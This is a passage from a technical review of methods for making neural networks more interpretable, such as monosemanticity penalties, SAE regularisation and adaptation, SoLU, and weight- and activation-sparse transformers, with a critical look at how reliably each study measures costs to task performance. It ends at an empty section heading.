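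The penalty applied only to units that the SAE had selected for at least one image in the batch. Without this restriction, the penalty keeps pushing down the activations of unselected units, and the reconstruction error doesn't push them back up. In one test with CLIP, removing the restriction increased the number of units that never activated from 40 to 2,514.

Both teams trained Top-k SAEs with 8,192 units and k = 64 on CLIP's embeddings of Open Images, and their results without a penalty agree to three decimal places. This allows a fairly direct comparison:

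| Training | R² | MonoScore |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.758 | 0.386 |
| Penalty on discarded activations | 0.759 | 0.424 |
| MonoLoss | 0.744 | 0.498 |

MonoLoss raised the score about three times as much, but it also reduced R² by 0.014. Jacquier and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest MonoScore without worsening reconstruction on a separate set of images, which helps explain why their R² didn't fall. A larger λ might have given a higher score and a lower R². Their figures are averages over three seeds.

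### Why fine-tuning needed an extra layer

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also added MonoLoss when fine-tuning image classifiers, where it could affect task performance. They first applied it to the network's existing last layer before the classifier, but the network overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the MonoScore high. They suggest this happened because the layer's original training hadn't prepared it for monosemantic features.

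They solved this by inserting a new linear layer just before the classifier and computing MonoLoss on the new layer's outputs. Two linear layers in a row can't compute anything a single one couldn't, so the addition doesn't make the classifier more powerful. But it gives the network a separate place to rearrange its features into more consistent units, while the existing layer can keep its features mixed together.

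With this change, accuracy rose slightly in most of the reported runs, and the new units were more selective. In one comparison of units with the same MonoScore rank, the unit trained with MonoLoss responded to 73 images, which were much more alike than the 2,837 images that the unit trained without it responded to.

The penalty scores only the added layer, so it doesn't directly reward making earlier layers easier to understand. Someone could learn which final features led to the label "ambulance" without learning how the network computed them. The layer's position may also help explain why MonoLoss avoided the large drops in accuracy that Leavitt and Morcos saw when they rewarded selectivity throughout the network, because features that line up with classes are useful just before the classifier.

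### Training a language model together with its SAEs

SAE regularisation changes the base model so that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can describe it more accurately. During training, SAEs are attached at several points in the language model, and the model's loss includes their reconstruction errors and sparsity penalties rather than scores for individual neurons. Training updates the weights of the model and the SAEs together.

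Without a correction, the model could lower this loss by shrinking its activations. Halving every activation could also halve an SAE's errors without making the activations any easier to break into features. Dividing the reconstruction loss by the size of the activations counteracts this.

In one small experiment, the researchers trained a four-layer version of GPT-2 to predict the works of Shakespeare one character at a time. They placed SAEs before and after every layer and aimed for an L0 of about 10. After training, they discarded these SAEs and fitted new ones to the finished model. An SAE trained alongside a model might fit it unusually well, so using new ones tests whether the model itself has become easier to describe.

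They compared regularised and ordinary models by inserting the new SAEs' approximations and measuring how much the prediction loss rose. At an L0 of about 50, the loss rose less in the regularised models at every position in the network, averaged over ten independently trained pairs of models and SAEs. The improvement was less reliable in the third layer, where regularisation sometimes made the SAEs worse.

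The regularised models also had a slightly lower task loss than ordinary models trained for the same number of steps. The researchers thought the penalty might be reducing overfitting, since the model was trained on the same text many times and even a model this small easily overfits it. They didn't know whether language models trained on much larger datasets would also benefit. They warned that large coefficients do worsen the model's predictions, and they had chosen their coefficients to make the effect on the SAEs easy to see.

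A better fit between model and SAE may not make the model easier to understand, since SAE units that each combine several features could also improve the fit. The researchers saw no sign of this when they worked with the features, but they didn't measure it systematically.

### Adapting a model to an existing SAE

Joint training means training the language model from scratch, which takes a huge amount of compute for a large model. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) instead starts with a trained model and a trained SAE. It freezes the SAE and makes small changes to the model around it.

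They make these changes with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA leaves it frozen and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, so that the layer computes

Wx + ABx.

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. With a rank of 8, A and B together contain 16,000 weights, and training changes only these.

Training pushes the adapted model, with the SAE inserted, to make the same predictions as the original model without it. At each word, it reduces the KL divergence between the two models' predicted probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. The loss contains no term for how understandable the features are, so it isn't an interpretability penalty in the usual sense. Sparsity comes from the SAE, which is already fixed.

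Training on 15 million tokens removed between 30% and 55% of the extra prediction loss that the SAEs caused. The method worked on models with up to 27 billion parameters and removed a greater proportion of this extra loss in larger models. Chen and colleagues estimate that the method is about ten million times faster than training the model from scratch alongside SAEs.

The improvement was especially large with several SAEs at once, since their errors build up. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation reduced the prediction loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. The reduction matters to researchers who want to trace how a feature in one layer affects features in later layers.

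The features became no easier to explain. When a language model rated how well short descriptions matched the features of one SAE, the score was 0.832 before adaptation and 0.830 after. In many of the experiments, the researchers adapted only the layers after the SAE, so its features responded to any given text exactly as before. Adaptation instead improved the later layers' ability to work with the SAE's imperfect approximation. In one test on Gemma-2-2B, adapting just the layer after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers.

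The effect on task performance depends on whether the SAE stays in the model. On MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Gemma-2-9B had these scores:

| Gemma-2-9B | Without the SAE | With the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.0% | 64.2% |
| Adapted model | 68.8% | 65.7% |

Suppose a company leaves the SAE in the model so that every answer is actually based on the SAE's features. Adaptation recovers 1.5 of the 5.8 points lost, so the model still scores 4.3 points below the original. If the company removes the SAE after adaptation, the model scores 68.8%, and the SAE again only approximates what the model is doing.

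Chen and colleagues conclude that adaptation doesn't harm general capabilities, and most of their results support this. Without the SAE, the adapted versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-27B scored 0.7 and 0.6 points higher on MMLU than the originals, but the adapted Gemma-2-9B scored 1.2 points lower. Each score has a standard error of 0.4 points, so that drop is about twice the standard error of the difference, if the two errors are independent.

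### Making neighbouring neurons alike

TopoLoss doesn't refer to concepts, images or SAEs. It assigns each neuron a fixed place on a two-dimensional grid and penalises differences between the incoming weights of neighbours:

L = L_task + α Σ |wᵢ − wⱼ|²

where the sum runs over adjacent neurons. If two neighbours have weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2), their contribution is 0.08. If the second neuron's weights are (−1, 0.5) instead, it is 4.25. Neurons with similar roles should therefore end up near each other, somewhat as they do in parts of the brain.

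Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested whether this also makes a network easier to interpret. At each penalty weight, they trained three small vision transformers (ViT-S) on 100 ImageNet classes, applying the penalty to one set of attention weights in each of the network's 12 blocks.

Their main measurement used activation patching, which copies activations from one input to another to see how the output changes. For a class such as "goldfish", they found the 16 neurons that goldfish images activated most. They copied these neurons' activations from a goldfish image into the network while it processed an image of something else, and recorded how much the network's score for the class changed. They divided this change by the change from copying the activations of 16 random neurons. A ratio of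 2 means the chosen neurons had twice as much effect as the random ones.

| α | Accuracy | Patching ratio | Neuron selectivity | Average distance between the 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2% | 1.68 | 0.234 | 10.60 |
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 2.27 | 0.235 | 10.53 |
| 1.0 | 59.6% | 2.79 | 0.236 | 9.95 |

The patching ratio rose with the penalty, while neuron selectivity hardly changed. Selectivity measures how unevenly a neuron responds to the classes, from 0 if it responds equally to all of them to 1 if it responds to only one. Ranka and colleagues conclude that the penalty concentrates the network's influence on each class into groups of neurons without making individual neurons more monosemantic. If so, examining the same number of neurons could explain more of a decision, although each neuron would still be hard to interpret by itself.

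The evidence for the higher patching ratio is weaker than the paper's headline statistic of p < 0.0001 suggests. That figure treats 20 classes in each of three networks as 60 independent observations, but classes tested in the same network share any peculiarities of its training run. Comparing the three networks at α = 1.0 with the three ordinary ones gives p = 0.082, so a difference at least this large would arise about 8% of the time if the penalty had no effect. The consistency across classes makes the effect more believable for these networks, but only more training runs could show how reliably the penalty produces it.

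The explanation in terms of neighbouring neurons is also uncertain. The researchers chose the 16 neurons by activation, without requiring them to be close together. At α = 1.0, the chosen neurons were on average only 6% closer together than in the ordinary network. At α = 0.1 there was no significant difference in distance, yet the patching ratio had risen from 1.68 to 2.27. Something other than position on the grid may account for much of the increase.

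SAEs fitted to the networks gave a less clear result. At α = 1.0, L0 fell by 11%, while the share of units that almost never activated rose from 0.2% to 3.8%. But accuracy alone accounted for 72% of the variation in L0 across the nine networks, so L0 might have fallen only because the network had learned less. The reported L0 values are also puzzling because they exceed 1,100, although the paper describes SAEs that keep 32 units active.

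The higher patching ratio didn't appear consistently in a smaller transformer with four layers. Its ratio was 1.19 without the penalty, 1.42 at α = 0.1 and 1.12 at α = 1.0, while its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 46.2% and then 45.7%. With only one training run at each value of α, these differences may be noise. The smaller network also differed from ViT-S in width and training time, so the experiment can't show whether depth caused the different result.

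## Sparsity and architecture built in from the start

Researchers can also build interpretability into a language model's architecture, so that it shapes the whole network during pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. The measured drawbacks range from almost no loss in task performance to a hundredfold or greater increase in compute.

Most of these designs change the feedforward layers of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feedforward layers, which process each position separately. The polysemantic language-model neurons described earlier are in feedforward layers.

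### A softmax in place of a sigmoid

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed one operation in these layers. In an ordinary feedforward layer, a neuron's activation depends only on its own input x. One common activation function, GeLU, is close to x multiplied by a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) uses a softmax instead:

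SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The sum runs over all the neurons in the layer, so a neuron with a large input reduces the activations of the others. This favours features that have a neuron to themselves. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and a feature can arrive either on one neuron, as (2, 0, 0, 0), or spread over all four, as (1, −1, 1, −1). The two inputs have the same length, but SoLU turns the first into (1.42, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), so the first output is more than twice as long as the second.

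SoLU by itself seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more. Elhage and colleagues recovered the performance by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. With it, models from 1 to 64 layers each performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. For the largest, with about 50 billion parameters, the figure was 1.01. Training slowed by less than 1%. Scores on separate tests were similar overall, although the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia.

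Some of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model of the same size, without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated it, then had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of neurons judged to have such a rule from about 35% to about 60%. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU fell about halfway between.

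In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% (20 of 60 neurons) to 42% (25 of 60), a difference that chance could easily produce. Neurons in a large model may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, or SoLU may work less well at that size.

The LayerNorm also casts doubt on the result that SoLU does not reduce accuracy. It turns (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) back into (1, −1, 1, −1), so later layers receive the spread-out feature at its original strength. Since LayerNorm cancels any overall change of scale, the division in the softmax has no effect on the model's output and changes only the activations before the LayerNorm, which are the ones the raters examined.

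Elhage and colleagues suspect that their models used this route to keep some features in superposition. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and unblinded, but he found the effect striking. If they are right, SoLU makes some features easier to find and others harder, and someone who looks only at the clear neurons could wrongly conclude that they understand the whole layer.

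The performance drop equivalent to 30–50% of the model's size may therefore be closer to the true effect of discouraging superposition. But it may overstate that effect, because the LayerNorm could have helped partly by correcting the scale of the activations, the original reason for adding it.

In a note added after publication, the researchers also became more pessimistic about their ratings. The ratings relied on each neuron's strongest activations, which show only whether the neuron is monosemantic when it is very active. A design that makes strong activations monosemantic can improve the rating even if weak activations remain mixed.

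### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues restricted the model's connections with the rule described earlier, which keeps only the largest weights after each training step, as few as one in a thousand. A weight set to zero can return, because the optimiser still calculates an update for it, which may make it large enough to displace another. The share of nonzero weights starts at 100% and falls gradually over the first half of training. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

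A neuron with only a few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. The researchers left one part dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow each other token. The table is easy to interpret, and with it the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs.

They measured interpretability by counting the connections in the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform a given task. The models were trained on Python code, and each of the 20 tasks was to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

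The search gave every node in the model an on-off switch. A node was a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the model's shared internal state. Switching a node off froze it at its average activation over the training data. An algorithm then adjusted the switches to reduce the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the algorithm used the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

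The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to predict the closing one. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even in this simple circuit, closing strings is only part of what they do.

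A second circuit let the researchers predict mistakes. The model averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far to determine whether to close one list or two nested ones. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model underestimate the nesting. The complete model made this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar capability. This is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone. However, the researchers hand-picked the three circuits they studied because they seemed simple, and each took about a day to study. Freezing nodes at their averages is also an imperfect test of whether a circuit reflects what the complete model does.

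The 16-fold difference in circuit size mentioned earlier is an average over these tasks. Widening a sparse model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights lowered the loss and also made the circuits smaller. A wider model has more places to put the same connections, and each neuron has fewer of them on average. For example, ten nonzero weights can be arranged among 100 positions in about 17 trillion ways, and among 1,000 positions in more than 10²³ ways.

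This improvement had not continued to large models. Gao and colleagues describe keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as an open challenge. Training on more text didn't solve the problem, because it lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

Hardware is one reason sparse models need so much more compute than comparable dense ones. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on the units built for this, but only about 60 trillion on its other units, which are better suited to scattered nonzero weights. Training also leaves many neurons permanently inactive, and choosing which weights to keep still requires dense calculations. The researchers see room for improvement in all these areas, but they argue that even specialised chips couldn't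 make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones, because each weight would need its own route from memory. They think models of this kind are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. A similar test with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. Users could keep the dense model, so task performance would not drop, but the explanation, like one from an SAE, would be only as good as its match to the dense model.

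### Testing weights one at a time

A small circuit explains how a model performs one task, but its weights may do other things in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description could cover everything a single weight is used for.

The researchers set one weight to zero and found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most. They showed these places to a language model, which wrote a short Python function meant to identify them, such as one that checks whether the current word is "import" or "from". They then set the weight to zero everywhere except where the function returned "true".

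Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where its function applies leaves the loss 0.0001 too high, the function accounts for 90% of the effect. In a separate test, the researchers restored the weight only where the function does not apply. If that leaves the loss 0.0008 too high, those places account for 20% of the effect. The score is the lower of 90% and 100% − 20%, so it is 80%. A weight had to score at least 75% to pass, and its function could apply to no more than half of the text, which ruled out descriptions that were too broad.

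They tested the code model from Gao and colleagues, two models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The percentages below cover only nonzero weights:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
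| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The strictest test lowered every figure, but it lowered those of the dense models most. The sparse story model's weights were less than twice as likely to be interpretable as the dense model's when judged on the original text alone, but more than six times as likely when judged on the ten new samples.

The two story models provide the best comparison because they have the same architecture. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero. If each model had a million weights, the sparse one would have about 20,000 nonzero weights, of which about 1,900 would have a reliable description and about 18,000 would not. The dense model would have about 15,000 weights with a reliable description and 985,000 without one. The two models may not predict text equally well, and these figures don't measure that difference.

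The descriptions specify when a weight matters, but not what it does. The functions also rely mainly on nearby tokens, so they would miss, for example, a weight that matters only inside an unfinished string. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their figures as a lower bound. Changing the language model that wrote the functions moved some rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

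### A few active neurons in a wide layer

Restricting activations can be simpler than restricting weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built small language models whose feedforward layers keep only the K largest activations at each position, as a Top-k SAE does. The sparse units are the model's own neurons, so there is no separate approximation. This rule sets an exact limit on how many neurons can be active, whereas SoLU only discourages a feature from spreading over many neurons.

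They trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by a language model, varying K and the number of neurons per layer. The main model has 8,192 neurons in each feedforward layer, of which eight can be active at a time.

To score the neurons, GPT-4o-mini read the passages that activated a neuron most and wrote a description. It then used only the description to decide which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would give a score of 0.5. The researchers averaged the results over 100 neurons from each model:

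| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small dense | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The two dense controls help separate the effect of sparsity from that of width. Making the dense model eight times wider raised the score by 0.06, while adding the sparsity rule at the same width raised it by 0.2. The 95% confidence intervals for the sparse model and the wide dense model don't overlap.

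The controls also allow a rough estimate of the extra weights and computation that sparsity requires. The sparse model needs eight times as many neurons as a dense model with the same loss, or about 4.2 million feedforward weights per layer instead of 0.5 million. It must calculate the inputs of all 8,192 neurons to find the eight largest, so even if it skips the inactive neurons' outputs, it performs about four times as many multiplications in those layers.

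At the same width, the cost appears as a higher loss. Korznikov and colleagues fitted the losses of all 35 models with

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of feedforward neurons divided by 256. According to this formula, a layer that is eight times wider has a loss about 8% lower. The sparse model's loss is 1.466, and the dense model with 1,024 neurons matches it, so a dense model with 8,192 neurons should have a loss of about 1.36. The task cost at equal width is then about 0.1 nats. This is only an approximation, because the formula fits all levels of sparsity together and doesn't match each model exactly.

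The formula also implies that reducing K from 64 to 8 requires a layer only about 2.3 times wider to keep the same loss. The researchers see this as a possible route to larger interpretable models. However, when layers were very wide and very sparse, with 16,384 neurons and eight active, 22.9% of the neurons almost never activated, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

Because the researchers knew the model's actual units, they could test interpretability tools against them. They trained an SAE on the output of one layer, with the same number of units and the same sparsity as the layer, and measured how closely each neuron's output direction matched the nearest direction in the SAE's dictionary. The average match was 0.465, where 1 is perfect. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. An SAE can therefore miss much of the structure even when it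 is the kind of structure SAEs are designed to find, which is an argument for building interpretable units into the model.

In another experiment, they trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy the sparse layer of 8,192. The copy was fairly accurate, but each dense neuron combined many sparse ones. For a typical dense neuron, about 150 sparse neurons made up 80% of the mixture. One dense neuron combined signals for body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. This fits the earlier explanation of superposition.

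All 35 models used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much the outcome would vary between training runs. The models are also tiny, and their neurons mostly respond to simple things such as loud noises, planning verbs or the moral at the end of a story. Neurons for more abstract ideas might not separate as cleanly.

### Single-neuron experts at equal compute

The main model in that study uses most of its feedforward compute on neurons that it then switches off. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) avoids this by choosing the neurons before calculating their activations. The design is an extreme form of the mixture-of-experts model described earlier, with only one neuron in each block.

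If z is the layer's input, the layer calculates

Σ gᵢ · wᵢᵒᵘᵗ (wᵢⁱⁿ · z)

where the sum runs over the eight neurons that a gating network has selected, gᵢ is the strength that it gives to neuron i, and the two w's are the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. A full layer adds together several such sums, each with its own neurons.

The gate saves compute by using two lists of scores to rank the neurons. With a million neurons, each list has 1,000 scores, and each neuron corresponds to a pair of entries, one from each list. The gate can then find the best pairs by calculating 2,000 scores instead of a million. Quadrupling the number of neurons only doubles the number of scores.

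Schug replaced every feedforward layer with this design and compared the results with two kinds of dense layer and two kinds of mixture-of-experts layer. He compared models trained with equal compute at four budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters. He measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The mixture-of-experts models used compute more efficiently than the dense ones, and the new layer was competitive at all four budgets. On this measure, sparsity did not worsen performance and may have improved it.

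The neurons have no activation function such as ReLU or GeLU, so the layer is linear once the gate has chosen its neurons. This should make the layer easier to analyse, and it also improved performance. At the largest budget, perplexity was 18.19 without an activation function and between 20.64 and 21.09 with one.

Comparing models at equal compute doesn't account for memory or running time. In the largest models, less than 0.1% of the feedforward parameters are active for any token, but all of them take up memory. Current processors also handle dense calculations better, so the same number of operations may take longer in a sparse model. The compute budgets were also small. An H100 GPU running at its full theoretical speed could finish the largest training run in under two hours, and the advantage might change with much longer training.

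There is also less evidence on interpretability than on performance. Schug trained a four-layer model on TinyStories and looked for positions in the text where the gate had selected similar neurons. For the word "dog", the closest matches included other animals, and for the name "Max" they were mostly other names. For "wore", even the closest matches were distant and had no obvious connection to the word. In prompts such as "The turtle was", he also swapped in the gate's selections from a prompt about a different noun. This moved the model's prediction moderately towards the adjective that went with the other noun.

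These tests show that the gate's choices are related to meaning and affect the output. But they were run only on the new design, so they don't show how much easier it is to interpret than a dense or ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Korznikov and colleagues measured a clear gain in interpretability but had to use a larger model to match the loss. Schug found competitive performance at equal compute but didn't measure interpretability in the same way. To measure both the interpretability gain and the performance at equal compute, a team would need to train the models with equal compute and apply the scoring test to them.

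### Building named concepts into Steerling-8B

The sparse designs leave researchers to work out what each neuron represents. Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, instead learns a list of named concepts during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team first extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, then trained a separate model that labelled over a trillion tokens with them.

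Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens. Just before the output, a concept module divides the model's internal state into known concepts, information those concepts don't cover, and a residual for whatever remains. Each output score is the sum of the contributions from these three parts. For example, if the score for the word "aspirin" is 5.0, the concept "medicine" might contribute 3.0 and everything else 2.0. A user can suppress a concept and see how the output changes.

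The concepts help produce the output, so the explanation doesn't depend on an approximation trained afterwards. But because the module sits at the end of the network, it doesn't explain what the earlier layers compute. The extra layer used with MonoLoss doesn't explain this either. If much of the score comes from the unlabelled parts, the named concepts explain only a little of it.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times more training compute. This shows that a model with such a module can be useful, but not how much the module lowers the score. Other groups trained the comparison models with different data and methods, and using less compute would probably lower Steerling-8B's score even without the module.

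Suppose the other models average 60 points and Steerling-8B scores 54. If Guide Labs trained the same model without concepts and it also scored 54, the entire gap would come from other differences between the models. If it scored 58, the concepts would have lowered the score by four points. If it scored 52, they would have raised it by two. The comparison with other groups' models is consistent with all three results.

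The researchers did train internal controls for a separate set of experiments. They compared ordinary language models, which predict one token after another, with diffusion models, training both with and without the concept module. They varied compute over three orders of magnitude and compared models of different sizes at each budget. These comparisons can isolate the module's effect much better than the benchmark scores.

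The team concludes that the module introduces a small, fixed offset for each type of model and that the performance penalty doesn't grow with scale. But the paper describes the offset as a shift in the "compute-optimal scaling exponents", which is ambiguous. Such exponents often describe how the best model size and amount of training data grow with compute, and a fixed shift in those is not the same as a fixed gap in loss. If the shift applied to the exponent of the loss, the relative gap would grow with compute, though it could grow slowly. For example, a difference of 0.002 in the exponent would widen the gap by only about 1.4% over a thousandfold increase in compute.

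The module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the researchers calculate that it would make up less than 1% of a frontier model with the same design, which supports the idea that the overhead stays small. They found that larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. These measures partly reflect what the training rewards, so they are weaker evidence that people would find larger models easier to understand.

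The drop in task performance at 8 billion parameters is less certain than the trend. The researchers predicted Steerling-8B's loss from their smaller models to within 0.11 nats. In the SoLU experiments, a difference of 0.01 nats usually corresponded to changing the model's size by about 5%, so an error of up to 0.11 nats could hide a substantial drop. Measuring it would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model without the concept module.

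## Measuring the drop in task performance

Even with a suitable baseline, two networks will almost never score the same, so a team has to decide whether a small gap comes from the interpretability objective or from chance. The half-point gap in the opening example could depend on which images were in the test set, on random choices during training, or on how many versions of the readable classifier the team tried before reporting one.

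### Chance variation in accuracy

A test set is a sample of the images that a classifier might encounter. If the classifier labels a proportion p of all such images correctly, its score on n randomly chosen ones has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which is roughly how far the score typically falls from p. For a classifier that is right about 80% of the time, the standard error is 0.40 percentage points with 10,000 test images and 0.18 points with 50,000.

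Accuracy also varies between training runs, because a random seed determines details such as the order of the training images. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 50 different seeds. Accuracy ranged from 75.25% to 75.69%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. Every run started from the same pretrained weights except in the last layer, so he suspects these figures understate the variation.

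Much of the variation in accuracy between seeds is luck with the particular images in the test set. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but he estimated that the standard deviation across the whole population of similar images was only about 0.03 points. When he split the test set in half, the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

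If a team trains with five seeds and uses the spread of the scores as the margin of error, it leaves out the error from the choice of test images, which all five runs share. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. If each model always gives the same answers, rerunning them shows no variation. But the number of correct answers would typically change by about five with a new set of 100 questions, so a lead of two is little evidence that one model is better.

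Choosing the best λ after seeing the results makes the penalty look better than it is. Suppose the penalty has no effect, the standard deviation between runs is 0.10 points, and the team trains one network at each of four values of λ. The best of the four will beat the baseline by about 0.10 points on average. Picard suspects that researchers who keep adjusting a model are often searching for lucky seeds without realising it. Choosing λ on one set of images and reporting accuracy on another removes most of a lucky run's advantage.

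### The MonoLoss fine-tuning results

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues fine-tuned two networks on three datasets with four values of λ. The table gives their accuracies in per cent, and the last column is the average change from the baseline over the four values:

| Network and dataset | λ = 0 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.07 | λ = 0.10 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.34 | 80.29 | 80.25 | 80.31 | 80.93 | +0.11 |
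| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 98.26 | 98.37 | 98.40 | 98.38 | 98.43 | +0.14 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.05 | 88.18 | 88.20 | 88.29 | 88.12 | +0.15 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 78.45 | 78.50 | 78.34 | 78.50 | 78.52 | +0.02 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 98.09 | 98.08 | 98.07 | 98.00 | 98.20 | 0.00 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 88.04 | 88.32 | 88.47 | 88.32 | 88.37 | +0.33 |

The MonoLoss paper concludes that MonoLoss consistently improves accuracy, but seven of the 24 penalised networks scored below their baseline, including three of the four ResNet-50s on ImageNet. The gains are consistent only in that at least one value of λ beat the baseline in every row, which could easily happen by chance. If the penalty did nothing, the baseline would have a one-in-five chance of being the best of the five networks in its row, so at least one value of λ would beat it 80% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance of this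 happening in all six rows is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the three small drops amount to between 15 and 45 images out of 50,000, well within sampling error. The gain of 0.59 points at λ = 0.10 is 295 images. If accuracy varies between seeds about as much here as in Picard's experiment, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.14 points. The gain is about four times that, so it is unlikely to be ordinary variation between seeds, even as the best of four attempts. However, accuracy stayed almost level up to λ = 0.07 and then jumped by 0.62 points, and the jump appears in only one run. The penalty may start to help abruptly at that strength, or something unusual may have happened in that run. Repeating λ = 0 and λ = 0.10 with several seeds would help to settle it.

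The CIFAR gains are small compared with the likely noise. Jordan showed that for tasks with two classes, the variance between runs on n test images is approximately the error rate divided by 2n, under an assumption about calibration that held closely in his tests. For his ten-class network, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.17 points, fairly close to the measured 0.15. It gives roughly 0.09 points for the CIFAR-10 networks in the table and 0.24 for the CIFAR-100 ones, so the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.35 on CIFAR-100. The largest gains, 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, are only slightly bigger than this, and each is the best of four attempts.

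On CIFAR-100, all eight penalised networks beat their baselines, but the four networks in each row share one baseline, so a single unlucky baseline run would make all four look better. This could account for the average gains of 0.15 and 0.33 points.

The paper reports a single accuracy for each setting, with no repeated seeds or error bars for fine-tuning, and doesn't mention a separate set of images for choosing λ. It also doesn't state whether the baseline had the extra linear layer that the penalised networks needed. The baseline's label, λ = 0, suggests that it was the same network with the penalty switched off. If it lacked the layer, the comparison mixes the layer's effect with the penalty's. For example, the layer might lower accuracy by 0.3 points and the penalty raise it by 0.3, and the table would show no change. The jump between λ = 0.07 and λ = 0.10 doesn't have this problem,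 since both networks had the layer.

The results therefore show no sign of a large drop in task performance at these penalty weights. They also provide little reliable evidence of a gain, except possibly for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

### Testing both networks on the same images

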